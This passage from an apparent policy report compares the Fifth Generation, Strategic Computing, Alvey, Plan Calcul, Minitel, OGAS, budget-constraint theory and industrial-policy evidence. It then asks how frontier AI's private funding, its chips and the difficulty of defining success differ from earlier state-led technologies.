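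The case for releasing weights is strongest for models whose abilities defenders have had time to prepare for. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause a disaster, because a release cannot be reversed. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but it could not delete the old one from other people's computers.

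## What happened when governments led the development of computing and AI?

In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each ran a national programme to build more intelligent computers. Before that, France had tried to create a computer industry under state direction, and the Soviet Union had tried to create a computer network. Most of these programmes missed their main goal, but for different reasons. Private companies made some of the same mistakes at the time.

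| Programme | Dates | Money | Who ran it | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAS, Soviet Union | Proposed 1962, refused 1970 | Never approved | Several ministries had to agree | A national network for managing the economy | Ministries built separate systems |
| Plan Calcul, France | 1966–1976 | Subsidies and public orders | The government, through a private company | A French computer maker | The company merged with a rival |
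| Minitel, France | 1982–2012 | The telephone monopoly's funds | The state telephone monopoly | Online services in every home | Millions of users, until the internet replaced it |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992, then extended | ¥54 billion | The industry ministry | Computers that reason | New research, but no competitive machine |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | The Pentagon's research agency | Machine intelligence for military use | Some lasting tools, but no general intelligence |
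| Alvey, Britain | From 1983, for five years | £350 million, including £200 million of public money | Two ministries and a research council | A more competitive computer industry | Better research links, but a weaker industry |

### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent the 1960s and 1970s helping Japanese firms catch up with IBM, the American company that dominated the computer market. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) describes several of these projects. In the best known, which ran from 1976 to 1980, the government paid ¥30 billion of the ¥72 billion cost of learning to make denser chips, and Japanese firms led the world in the technology by the end. The firms knew what to aim for because American companies had largely set the direction.

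The Fifth Generation project, which MITI announced in 1981, had no such model to copy. Its planners wanted computers for the 1990s that would understand speech, reason and explain their conclusions. Work began in April 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT, with researchers on loan from eight electronics firms. MITI had expected the firms to match government funding, but they sent only staff, at the government's expense. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

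ICOT based its software on *logic programming*. A logic program lists facts and rules from which the computer proves an answer, whereas an ordinary program lists the steps the computer should carry out. For example, a logic program might contain the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent, and the rule that a parent of someone's parent is their grandparent. If a user asks for Cara's grandparent, the computer searches for a parent of Cara who also has a listed parent, finds Bob, and answers "Ann".

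*Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 2009) explains the appeal of logic programming. One language could be used for AI, databases and specifying software, and it seemed to suit parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. When several rules might answer a question, each processor can try a different one. The project's director also thought logic programming extremely well suited to human language (Fuchi, 1987, *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*). ICOT planned a machine with 1,000 processors that would make at least 100 million logical steps a second, about 1,000 times as many as a typical workstation of the time.

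Both parts of the bet ran into trouble. An ordinary logic program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. Coordinating this across hundreds of processors is hard, so ICOT's main language made a program commit to one rule. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but they lost much of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

Extra processors also help only with work that programmers can divide. If a share *s* of a program has to run in sequence, *N* processors make the whole program faster by a factor of at most:

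1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If *s* is 5%, 256 processors make the program 18.6 times as fast, and 1,000 processors, nearly four times as many, make it only 19.6 times as fast.

Meanwhile, general-purpose computers were improving quickly. Suppose a specialised machine is five times as fast as an ordinary one when designed, but takes four years to build. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, the new machine is only 25% faster than they are when it appears, and they catch up about eight months later. Makers of ordinary computers could also spread the cost of a new design over many customers, whereas ICOT had no customers. IBM spent about ¥370 billion on research in 1982, nearly seven times ICOT's budget for the whole decade.

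MITI found it hard to change the plan. According to a 1992 article in *Nature*, cited by Ray, other approaches looked more promising by the mid-1980s, but MITI had promised the finance ministry a 1,000-processor machine and felt bound to continue. One of those approaches was neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems. When ICOT presented its results in 1992, its three largest machines had 256 processors each. NEC, one of the eight firms, left its logo off the equipment it exhibited, reportedly to avoid public association with the project. MITI then extended the work by two years, partly so that researchers could rewrite ICOT's programs to run on conventional computers.

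### What did the Fifth Generation achieve?

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics judge the project by the wrong standard, because it was meant to provide basic research for the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. There is some support for this view, since the project had no military purpose, and ICOT welcomed foreign visitors and gave its software away. But the project's planners had also promised something useful. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his own description of the project from ten years earlier, when he understood its ultimate goal to be systems for the major computer applications of the next decade. He also expected it to raise Japan's prestige and counter the charge that the country only exploited other people's ideas.

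Many specialists admired the research. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) says that most foreign researchers considered the project's vision a great success and its uncompetitive hardware the main failure. He found the working environment as good as at IBM's research laboratory in New York State. Tick specialised in logic programming and had worked at ICOT on a visitor's grant, so he knew the project well but was hardly neutral. Another evaluator's *Evaluation Report* called the project "an outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could guide the design of hardware and software together. That judgment is about computer science and can be correct even if the computers did not sell.

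The project also trained people. Ray reports that 184 researchers, all under 35, worked at the institute in its first ten years, and he thinks their experience may be one of the project's more important benefits. The budget comes to about ¥290 million per researcher, which would be extravagant for training alone, but it also paid for machines, software and research contracts with the firms.

### Driving research with military demonstrations

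Japan's announcement alarmed other governments. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes a worldwide race that lasted more than a decade. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned Americans in 1983 that they would fall behind unless they made a similar effort.

The American reply, Strategic Computing, came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA spent $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. By 1985 it was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry.

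DARPA's managers planned to use military demonstrations to guide the research. They chose a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle, for example, would have to recognise a road quickly enough to steer. That requirement would determine how good its vision software had to be and, in turn, how fast its computer had to run. Visible demonstrations would also help DARPA justify the spending to Congress.

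This plan resembled Apollo's, in which contractors built separate parts for NASA to combine. But NASA's engineers understood the physics of reaching the Moon, while nobody knew how to make a computer see or reason. The vehicle could not use vision software that was late, and setting a deadline did not make the underlying discovery more likely.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which used a video camera and a laser scanner to find its way. It eventually followed a paved road for up to 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 kilometres an hour, which was impressive for the 1980s but useless on a battlefield. The demonstrations also gave Martin Marietta a reason to make it work on one test road, when the army needed a vehicle that could cope with unfamiliar ground.

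Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding sharply because he did not think AI was the next big advance. The cuts hurt researchers, but they show that a public agency can abandon a technical programme before its planned end. MITI, Japan's industry ministry, was inflexible partly because of its bargain with the finance ministry, not simply because it was a government body.

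Several parts of Strategic Computing lasted. Research on self-driving vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon University, which built the Navlab vehicles in a related project. In 1995 a later Navlab steered itself for about 98% of a journey across the United States, while people controlled its speed. The programme also supported advances in parallel computers and produced DART, a planning tool that the American military used to move people and supplies during the Gulf War of 1991. DARPA later claimed that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in the previous 30 years.

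DARPA had a stake in that estimate, but military planners clearly found DART useful. They had an urgent problem and could tell whether the software solved it. The army had no comparable use for a vehicle that drove slowly along a paved road.

### Britain's research without buyers

British officials considered joining the Japanese project but feared Japan mainly wanted the expertise of British universities, so they set up the Alvey programme instead. Ray, who helped evaluate the programme, describes about 200 joint projects between companies and universities, typically lasting around three years. The research was *pre-competitive*, meaning it stopped well short of a product so that rival firms could share it.

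Alvey succeeded in bringing researchers together. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities previously had very little contact, even within the same country. He thinks the Japanese project's main effect abroad was the new ways of organising research.

Alvey's products were disappointing. Partners had to agree on who would own their inventions before the government paid them, which delayed many projects, and they could change direction only if everyone agreed. The evaluators called the failure to improve competitiveness the programme's "major disappointment". British firms lost market share during the programme, and some major ones came under foreign ownership. Fujitsu, one of ICOT's eight partners, bought control of ICL, Britain's main computer maker, in 1990.

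Alvey does not deserve all the blame for the decline, since British firms were losing ground before it began and might have done worse without it. But most of the research had no customer waiting for it, and the participating companies often had weak links between their laboratories and factories. SIGMA, a Japanese software programme, had a similar problem. It brought together 194 organisations at a cost of ¥25 billion to build better programming tools, but the tools had no clear advantage over existing ones. Ray adds that some of the companies meant to sell them were selling rival systems.

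### France's protected computer maker

France began Plan Calcul because it could not rely on American suppliers. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let American companies export powerful computers to the French atomic energy agency, which wanted them for work on a hydrogen bomb. General Electric had also bought control of Bull, France's leading computer maker. In July 1966 President de Gaulle approved the plan to build a national computer industry, and the government arranged the merger that created CII.

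CII was privately owned, but the government subsidised its research and steered public bodies towards its machines. Its first large computer was an American design sold under a French name. The company sold only about a hundred of its most powerful model, the Iris 80. Its small computer, the Mitra 15, did better, selling nearly 8,000 units by 1985, mostly in France. In 1975 the government abandoned a European partnership with Siemens and Philips, and CII merged with Honeywell-Bull the following year. The state nationalised Bull in 1982, privatised it in the 1990s and has since taken ownership again. The plan's computer science institute, now called Inria, is still operating half a century after the merger.

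Protection probably weakened CII, because public customers bought its computers for reasons other than price and performance. But Japan had also protected its computer makers from foreign competition, and they became formidable exporters. Ray offers a likely explanation. MITI tried in the early 1970s to merge six manufacturers into two or three groups, but they refused and kept competing with one another. Because MITI had several manufacturers to choose from, it could punish failure, and it left Oki out of the chip project partly because Oki had not made use of earlier research. The French government had built its plan around CII alone, so it could not drop the company without giving up the plan. France's smaller home market would also have made it hard to sustain several competing manufacturers.

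### A computer terminal in every home

Minitel was more successful because it gave ordinary people something they could use at once. In 1982 France's state telephone monopoly began offering its subscribers a free terminal to replace the printed directory. The terminal was a small screen and keyboard that plugged into the telephone line. People soon also used it to book train tickets, check bank accounts and exchange messages. France had about nine million terminals by the late 1990s.

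The free terminal solved a problem that had held back similar systems elsewhere. Customers would not pay for a terminal until there were useful services, which companies would not create until there were customers. The telephone monopoly could afford to supply the terminals first and earn the money back from calls. Private companies ran most of the services. The monopoly charged users by the minute and passed on part of the money to these companies, so even a small business could sell a service without collecting payments itself.

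Bell Canada launched a similar system, Alex, in 1988. Its terminals were based on Minitel's, but customers had to lease them for $7.95 a month. Alex had only 32,000 members in 1991 and closed in 1994. The comparison is rough because Alex started six years after Minitel, when more people owned a computer, but the monthly charge probably discouraged some customers.

Minitel's design hardly changed as personal computers improved. The terminals were slow and showed mostly text, and every service depended on the telephone company's network and billing. The internet, which had grown out of public research networks such as NSFNET, let people connect better machines and invent services without needing one company's permission. Because Minitel earned money, its owner also had little reason to replace it. In 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that it could slow France's move to newer technology.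 Minitel still had ten million connections a month in 2009 and closed in 2012 after thirty years, a long life for an online service. The web also overtook private American services such as CompuServe and Prodigy.

### The Soviet network that ministries blocked

In 1962 Victor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a computer network to manage the Soviet economy. The network, later called OGAS, would have connected a main centre in Moscow to up to 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals over telephone lines. Factories would report their output and supplies, and planners would adjust targets using current figures instead of old paper reports.

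The plan threatened almost everyone whose cooperation it needed. Factory managers and their ministries often understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets, and accurate central data would have exposed them. The Central Statistical Administration did not want to lose its role in collecting economic data, and the finance ministry did not want a rival body to control such a powerful system. The armed forces would not share their computers with civilian planners. Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, lost his post after he proposed sharing them in 1959.

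In October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund the national computer network proposed under OGAS, which the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed. The following year's Communist Party congress endorsed only an expansion of local systems. Ministries built their own computer centres, many of which could not exchange data.

None of these ministries sought profit, but each wanted to protect its budget, staff and authority, and their rivalry kept OGAS from being tried. We do not know whether it would have worked. Soviet computers and telephone lines were unreliable, and managers could have typed false figures into a terminal as easily as they wrote them on paper.

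The US defence research agency paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, from its own budget and did not need several departments to approve a national plan. The network connected its first four computers in 1969.

Rivalry helped Japan's chip project. According to Ray, MITI started it partly because NTT, the public telephone company, had launched a similar one and MITI thought NTT was intruding on its area of responsibility. Unlike the Soviet ministries, which could only block one another, each Japanese body could fund its own project.

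### Which failures did companies share?

Private companies made wrong technical bets too. Symbolics sold computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and went bankrupt in 1993 after ordinary workstations caught up. Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers with DARPA's support, went bankrupt in 1994. Few companies were investing heavily in neural networks in the 1980s either, so they were not much better than MITI at predicting which technologies would succeed.

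Companies found it easier than governments to change course, though some did so only by closing their computer businesses. RCA and General Electric stopped making computers in the early 1970s because they could not keep up with IBM. Ray also describes a research centre in Munich that ICL, Bull and Siemens founded in 1984 without government funding. It was about half the size of ICOT, chose more modest projects and shifted its priorities as its owners' needs changed. MCC, a consortium of American companies, began with long-term research and later focused more on results its members could use sooner.

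Weak demand and reluctance to cooperate were also common in business. Bell Canada had too few customers for Alex, and the companies in Japan's chip project guarded their knowledge so closely that fewer than 20% of its patents were jointly owned. An ordinary company would have found it harder to get the protection CII had, which depended on a government being willing to keep buying. The ministries' power to stop OGAS was also unusual, since a company such as NEC could not forbid Fujitsu to build a computer.

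## Under what conditions do such regimes succeed or fail?

*The Technology Pork Barrel*, a study by the economists Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), found that only one of six American technology programmes repaid what the public had spent on it. The six were a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. The satellites led to an industry worth billions of dollars, but the benefits of the other five programmes did not exceed their costs.

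In an interview with Anne Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that research money buys information about whether an idea will work, so a programme is not a failure just because it lost money. If the results are bad, she said, the government should change the programme. Solar cells passed this test because the technology had improved, even though it did not yet have a large market. In the other four cases, the government carried on despite bad results.

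The case for the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee rested on forecasts from the 1960s that demand for electricity would grow fast, uranium would be scarce and the nuclear industry would boom. By 1975, Cohen says, none of this was still true, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As the estimated cost rose, it cut the smaller research projects that might have been useful later.

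The project survived because companies in many congressional districts held subcontracts, which gave members of Congress a reason to protect it whether or not anyone needed the reactor. Cohen adds that research managers understand this and prefer large projects, because small ones are easy to cut. According to an article from the free-market Cato Institute, supporters of a programme may also be reluctant to let many projects fail, since opponents will use each failure as evidence against the whole programme.

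Some goals also suit central direction better than others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. Everyone could agree on what counted as a Moon landing, and engineers could test most of the parts beforehand. A government that wants poor children to read better depends on parents, teachers and local officials who may disagree about what to do. Nobody has a method that works in every school, and giving one agency more money and authority doesn't produce one.

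Nelson's distinction helps predict whether a government can achieve its goal, but not whether the goal is worth achieving. A supersonic airliner is as easy to check as a Moon landing, because observers can measure whether it flies faster than sound. But a successful flight would not show whether enough passengers would pay to fly in one.

### Why funders rescue bad projects

Governments also keep paying for reasons other than politics. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980 to explain why state firms in socialist economies had so little financial discipline, which he attributed to their managers' expectation of a rescue. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin in which a sensible funder with no political motives still pays for bad projects.

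Here is a made-up example based on that model. A laboratory asks the government for $100 million. A good project needs no more than that, but a bad one will need another $100 million, and only the laboratory knows which kind it has. A bad project, once finished, returns $375 million with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The government can raise *p* by supervising the work closely, which costs about $234*p*² million. Its best choice is a *p* of 0.8, which costs $150 million, so on average a finished project is worth:

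0.8 × $375 million − $150 million = $150 million

The two payments come to $200 million, so the project loses $50 million overall. The government would have refused to fund it at the start, but it discovers the problem only after making the first payment. Stopping then would mean losing $100 million rather than $50 million, so it pays again. The government is right to ignore the first $100 million, because that money is spent whatever it decides. But the laboratory's managers can predict this decision, so they apply for money even when they know the project is bad.

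Announcing a rule against rescues does not solve the problem, because the government would save $50 million by breaking it. Maskin and Xu explain how dividing the money between funders can work better. Suppose the first funder has only $100 million, and the laboratory has to find the rest elsewhere. If the two funders split the return equally, the first gets only half the benefit of its supervision, so it supervises less and *p* falls to 0.4. The second funder would then pay $100 million for an expected return of 0.4 × $187.5 million, or $75 million, so it refuses. No other split would make it willing to pay. Managers won't apply with a bad project if having it abandoned would damage their careers.

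Political motives make a rescue more likely. Suppose finishing the project would cost another $100 million and produce only $60 million of value after the cost of supervision. Finishing it would lose a further $40 million, but a government that valued the jobs at $50 million would still pay. Clinch River looks more like this case. Private firms can expect rescues too, and Maskin and Xu cite the American government's bailout of savings banks.

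A funder that cannot trust itself to stop funding failing projects may become too cautious about choosing new ones. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that such funders rely on bureaucratic checks before they pay, which delay new ideas and reject some promising ones. These checks do the most harm when little is known about a technology in advance. Guo reports that drug companies with more research alliances with small independent firms also invented more new drugs. That fits the theory, though successful companies may simply attract more partners.

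### Norway's three oil bodies

Since 1972 Norway has divided responsibility for its oil among three public bodies. Statoil, the national oil company, explored for and produced oil, a ministry set policy, and a separate regulator supervised all the oil companies, including Statoil. The US Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, both promoted and regulated reactors. Norway did so well that the World Bank and others began recommending its system to other countries.

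Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) tested this advice in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* by comparing ten countries with very different arrangements. They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the three jobs. Which arrangement worked depended on how capable the country's public institutions were and whether its leaders faced real political competition.

| | Strong political competition | Unchallenged leaders |
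|---|---|---|
| Capable institutions | Separation can work well | One body can often do all three jobs, but a change of leadership may upset this |
| Weak institutions | The hardest case: nobody can control the whole industry, and separate bodies are difficult to set up | One body may do better until the country has more expertise |

An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, covered eight countries and cited Nigeria as an example of the hardest case. It advised reformers there to aim for small, lasting improvements in expertise. Angola, where one national company long handled almost everything, built a productive oil industry. But the paper did not examine whether such arrangements made people better off, and a government can run its oil fields efficiently while most of the money goes to a small elite.

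Separation is hard for a poor country because it needs three sets of experts. A national oil company can often pay more than the civil service, so it has a better chance of hiring the few engineers available. *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) examined this problem in ten countries: Angola, Brazil, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Gabon, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. It scored each country's administration, education and knowledge of the oil industry from 1 to 5, as they stood when the country set up or reformed its system. A country counted as low-capacity if it scored 1 or 2 on at least two of the three.

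Low-capacity countries had more technical and economic success when they concentrated people and money in the national oil company. Concentrating power in a ministry was easier but usually worked badly. But giving one body too much power could make it less accountable. Some countries might start with a dominant company and split up its roles later, though Heller and Marcel think this works only if other institutions are strong enough by then to check the company.

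These conclusions rest on few countries, and Heller and Marcel based some of the scores on their own judgement. They point out that geology matters far more than institutions. Norway already had a competent civil service and a long democratic tradition. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Statoil by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad, attributes the country's success to much more than a formula. PESD, the Stanford University energy programme that published the study, calls the history "messy and political" but credits Norway with curbing Statoil's excesses at a few key moments.

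### Newer evidence that state support can work

Recent research is more favourable to government intervention than *The Technology Pork Barrel* was. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews studies of *industrial policy*, which it defines as government attempts to change what an economy produces in pursuit of a public goal. This includes both large research programmes such as Apollo and subsidies for ordinary factories.

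Older studies often found that the most heavily subsidised industries performed worst, and many economists concluded that subsidies did not work. Juhász and colleagues show why this does not follow, using a simple model of an industry's performance, *g*:

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

*A* is what the industry could achieve if markets worked perfectly, and *θ* is how badly they fail, from 0 to 1. The subsidy *s* also runs from 0 to 1. The last term is the cost of subsidising, which rises faster as the subsidy grows, and *φ* is higher for a less capable government. Suppose that *A* and *φ* are both 10 and *α(s)* is *s*². A government that cares only about performance would then choose these subsidies:

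| | Mild market failure (θ = 0.2) | Severe market failure (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Best subsidy | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Performance without it | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Performance with it | 8.1 | 3.6 |

The industry with the larger subsidy benefits more from it but still performs much worse. A corrupt government that gave money to its friends could produce the same pattern, so one cannot tell good policy from bad by the pattern alone.

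The newer studies therefore look for *natural experiments*, in which something other than an industry's prospects determined how much support it received. Napoleon's blockade of Britain from 1806 to 1813, for example, protected cotton spinners in some French regions more than in others. Juhász found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised mills and kept their lead after the blockade ended. South Korea began its drive to build up heavy industry and chemicals because its leaders feared for the country's security. Lane found that output and productivity rose in the chosen industries, and that the industries that bought from them gained too.

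Other results were less encouraging. Protected North American shipbuilders switched from wood to metal in the late nineteenth century, but there is little sign that they could compete abroad. A study of steel policies across many countries found that, in developing countries, support for the steel industry hurt the exports of industries that used steel, the opposite of Lane's result for South Korea.

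Juhász and colleagues also caution that two successes of public research built on existing expertise. Gross and Sampat found that wartime research contracts had lasting effects on American invention, but the entire long-run effect came from the 5% of clusters that were most inventive in 1930. Apollo raised manufacturing output in the places where NASA spent its money, but NASA favoured places that already specialised in space technology. A government that starts with little expertise should probably expect smaller gains from public research.

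Natural experiments show what happens when an industry receives support by historical accident, but critics of industrial policy worry about what happens when politicians choose which industries to support. Most of these studies also measure whether output, jobs or investment rose, not whether the gain was worth the cost. Juhász and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also rely partly on their own earlier research.

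The favourable studies can therefore be right without contradicting Cohen and colleagues. Clinch River could have created plenty of jobs in Tennessee and still wasted public money. The two groups also agree that it is important to stop failing projects. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government does not need to pick winners reliably, so long as it can "let losers go". The US government backed the solar company Solyndra long after its prospects had gone and lost money on the loan guarantee, but a similar guarantee helped Tesla survive. In Chile, four successful projects, including salmon farming, reportedly paid for all the other ventures of a public foundation. By that standard, one success in six is not necessarily a bad result if the government ends the other five projects early.

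### Conditions with good support

Three conditions have support from comparisons of several programmes, countries or industries, as well as a good explanation of why they matter.

- Officials can stop the funding, but it is otherwise secure. Failure to stop was what four of Cohen and colleagues' six programmes had in common, and the model of repeated rescues explains why stopping is hard. Juhász and colleagues recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed way to reverse course. In research agencies modelled on DARPA, managers add or drop milestones in nearly half of all projects, and can cut one project's budget without threatening the agency. The evidence that funding should be secure is thinner. Cohen recalls that money for alternative energy "dropped like a rock" when oil became cheap, and Noll notes that American research budgets tend to rise with new security threats and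 fall when the country is fighting a war.
- The buyer can judge the work. The oil studies found that expertise in government affected which arrangements a country could use at all. Heller and Marcel counted knowledge of the oil industry as part of this expertise, but they combined it with administration and education, so their result does not isolate the kind of skill that let NASA's engineers check a contractor's design. DARPA gets that skill by recruiting programme directors from universities and industry for three-year terms.
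- Rivals try different approaches. One study in Juhász and colleagues' review found that Chinese subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries, while tariffs and loans did not. A government with several candidates can also drop one without abandoning its goal, which was difficult for Japan's Fifth Generation project once it had committed itself to logic programming. Rivalry costs more, however, and few countries could afford two Moon programmes.

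### Conditions that are only plausible

The other four conditions rest mainly on individual cases and reasoning.

- People outside the programme can check whether it has met its goal. Nelson's argument is persuasive, and officials cannot easily stop a failing project if nobody agrees on what failure would look like. But none of these studies compares a large number of programmes with clear and vague goals. A fixed target can also mislead researchers who are still learning what is possible, which is one reason that DARPA-style agencies revise their milestones.
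- A separate body regulates safety. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest is a good argument for this. The oil studies do not settle the matter, because they judged countries mainly on production, revenue and accountability, and did not compare accident rates. Their warning about expertise still applies, since a regulator without its own specialists has to rely on the operator's account of the risks.
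- The people who oversee the programme answer to the public. Norway could restrain Statoil when it became too powerful, and Heller and Marcel found that concentrated power made accountability worse. But several unchallenged leaders also ran productive oil industries, so public oversight may matter more for who benefits than for how much a programme produces.
- The government decides in advance when it will end the programme or hand it over. A long-running Italian policy to develop the country's south offers some encouragement, because its effect on local employment grew after the support ended. That happened mostly in places with good prospects, and the study did not test whether a rule agreed at the start made the difference. Such a rule would not have forced Congress to cancel Clinch River in 1975, but it would have required the project's supporters to explain why the country still needed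 a breeder reactor.

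## How does AI differ from the technologies that states once led?

In 1942 DuPont had engineers who could build a plutonium plant, but only the US government was willing to pay for one. The government could therefore decide what the plant made and who owned it. Companies developing frontier AI have the engineers and can also raise the money. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, writes that AI's investment, intellectual property and main actors are mostly private. He was US deputy secretary of energy and later ran Centrus, USEC's successor.

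### The cost comparison

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The same share today would be about $127 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses company forecasts to put the combined capital investments of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $127 billion in about nine weeks.

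US GDP ran at an annual rate of $31.8 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions* (2026). The midpoint of the companies' range, $730 billion, is about 2.3% of that. The share for the whole year will be slightly lower because the economy has grown since. In February, when the companies' plans were smaller, the investment firm Apollo Global Management put the share at about 2% (Fortune, 2026).

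Not all of this money pays for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company invested in the third quarter. Data centres also run search engines, social networks and company databases. The companies do not report their AI investment separately, so any estimate is rough. The website AI Frontier puts AI's share at 60% for Amazon, 85% for Google's parent company, 90% for Microsoft and 95% for Meta. Some of the money also goes abroad. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that about 70% of such spending takes place in the United States.

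| What the figure covers | Amount in 2026 | Share of US GDP | Compared with Apollo's peak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital investment by the four companies | $730 billion | 2.3% | 5.7 times |
| Only the AI part | $588 billion | 1.8% | 4.6 times |
| Only the AI part, within the United States | $412 billion | 1.3% | 3.2 times |

Even the lowest estimate is about three times Apollo's share, and it leaves out every other AI company as well as salaries, which Apollo's budget covered. But a government might not have to spend this much to develop its own AI, because the companies use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to train new models.

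### Who pays for the data centres?

The four companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2025 their businesses brought in $402 billion in cash and they invested $257 billion. In the same months of 2026 they invested $497 billion, almost all of the $498 billion that came in, according to a Turkish financial site's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares.

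The companies now borrow heavily as well. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to the Italian outlet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", but some shareholders are nervous. Google's parent lost more than 12% of its market value on the first trading day after it published its third-quarter results.

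Congress could end Apollo by refusing to pay for more missions. It cannot stop AI companies this way because they are not spending its money. Investors could, but they would judge whether AI is profitable, not whether it is safe. Debt also strengthens the commercial incentive, since a company has to repay its lenders on time even if its next model needs another year of testing.

The government still has other kinds of influence. Data centres need building permits, imported equipment and a great deal of electricity. Poneman cites projections that they will use 9% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4%. A government could make fast approval of new power plants conditional on AI safety tests. It would have more bargaining power if investors lost confidence and the companies needed public money.

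A government would find it harder to recruit AI experts than the United States did to recruit scientists for the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. Martin and Halina explain in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that many of Europe's leading physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and that the war then let the government recruit almost everyone with the relevant skills. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, and many would refuse to move to a secret government laboratory. A government could instead pay them to work where they are, as NASA did with its contractors' engineers.

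### Millions of customers and no agreed finish line

The US government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. It had less success with energy technology, which companies and households had to want to buy. In 2008 dollars, it spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, compared with $98 billion on Apollo. The Congressional Research Service points out that energy researchers were supposed to find a variety of energy sources that would sell and do less damage to the environment, and that these goals sometimes conflicted.

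AI resembles energy in both respects. About 18% of American firms were using it by early 2026, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas (2026), and they want different things from it. A bank may want a cheap model and a hospital a reliable one, while the government may want one that refuses to help attackers. Having so many customers also lets companies find out quickly which products are useful, an advantage that Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked.

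It is also hard to say when an AI programme has succeeded. The first atomic test showed that the Manhattan Project's bomb worked. Martin and Halina note that researchers do not agree on how to recognise *artificial general intelligence*, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A government could set a narrower goal, such as finding security flaws in hospital software before criminals do, and test whether a model achieves it. Safety is harder to test, because a model that behaves well in a thousand trials may still fail in a situation nobody tried.

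Martin and Halina also argue that the Manhattan Project could rely on about half a century of atomic physics, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. This objection to a large AI programme is weaker than it sounds, because companies have improved their models fairly predictably by using more data and computing power, without a theory of intelligence. But without such a theory, it is hard to know in advance what a more capable model will do.

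### Chips as the new fissionable material

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to the plutonium and enriched uranium that let the US government control atomic energy. Frontier models need huge numbers of them, and very few factories can make them. The most important manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan. Apricitas reports that most US imports of AI-related computers and parts come from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia, and that the computers from Mexico mostly contain Taiwanese chips.

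Large data centres are also hard to hide from government inspectors. Two projects in Louisiana and Texas, of which Meta owns 20%, are expected to cost about $41 billion.

Chips also become outdated, which makes it easier to put pressure on a country by cutting off its supply. Google expects its servers to remain useful for about six years, so a country that could not buy or make new chips would soon fall behind. A country with a stockpile of plutonium can ignore an embargo, because plutonium-239, the kind used in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

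Unlike fissionable material in 1946, chips have many ordinary uses. If Congress took over every advanced chip today, it would also take over the computers used for search engines, online shops and medical research. A more realistic law would cover only the largest groups of chips, but someone would have to decide how large a group must be for the law to apply.

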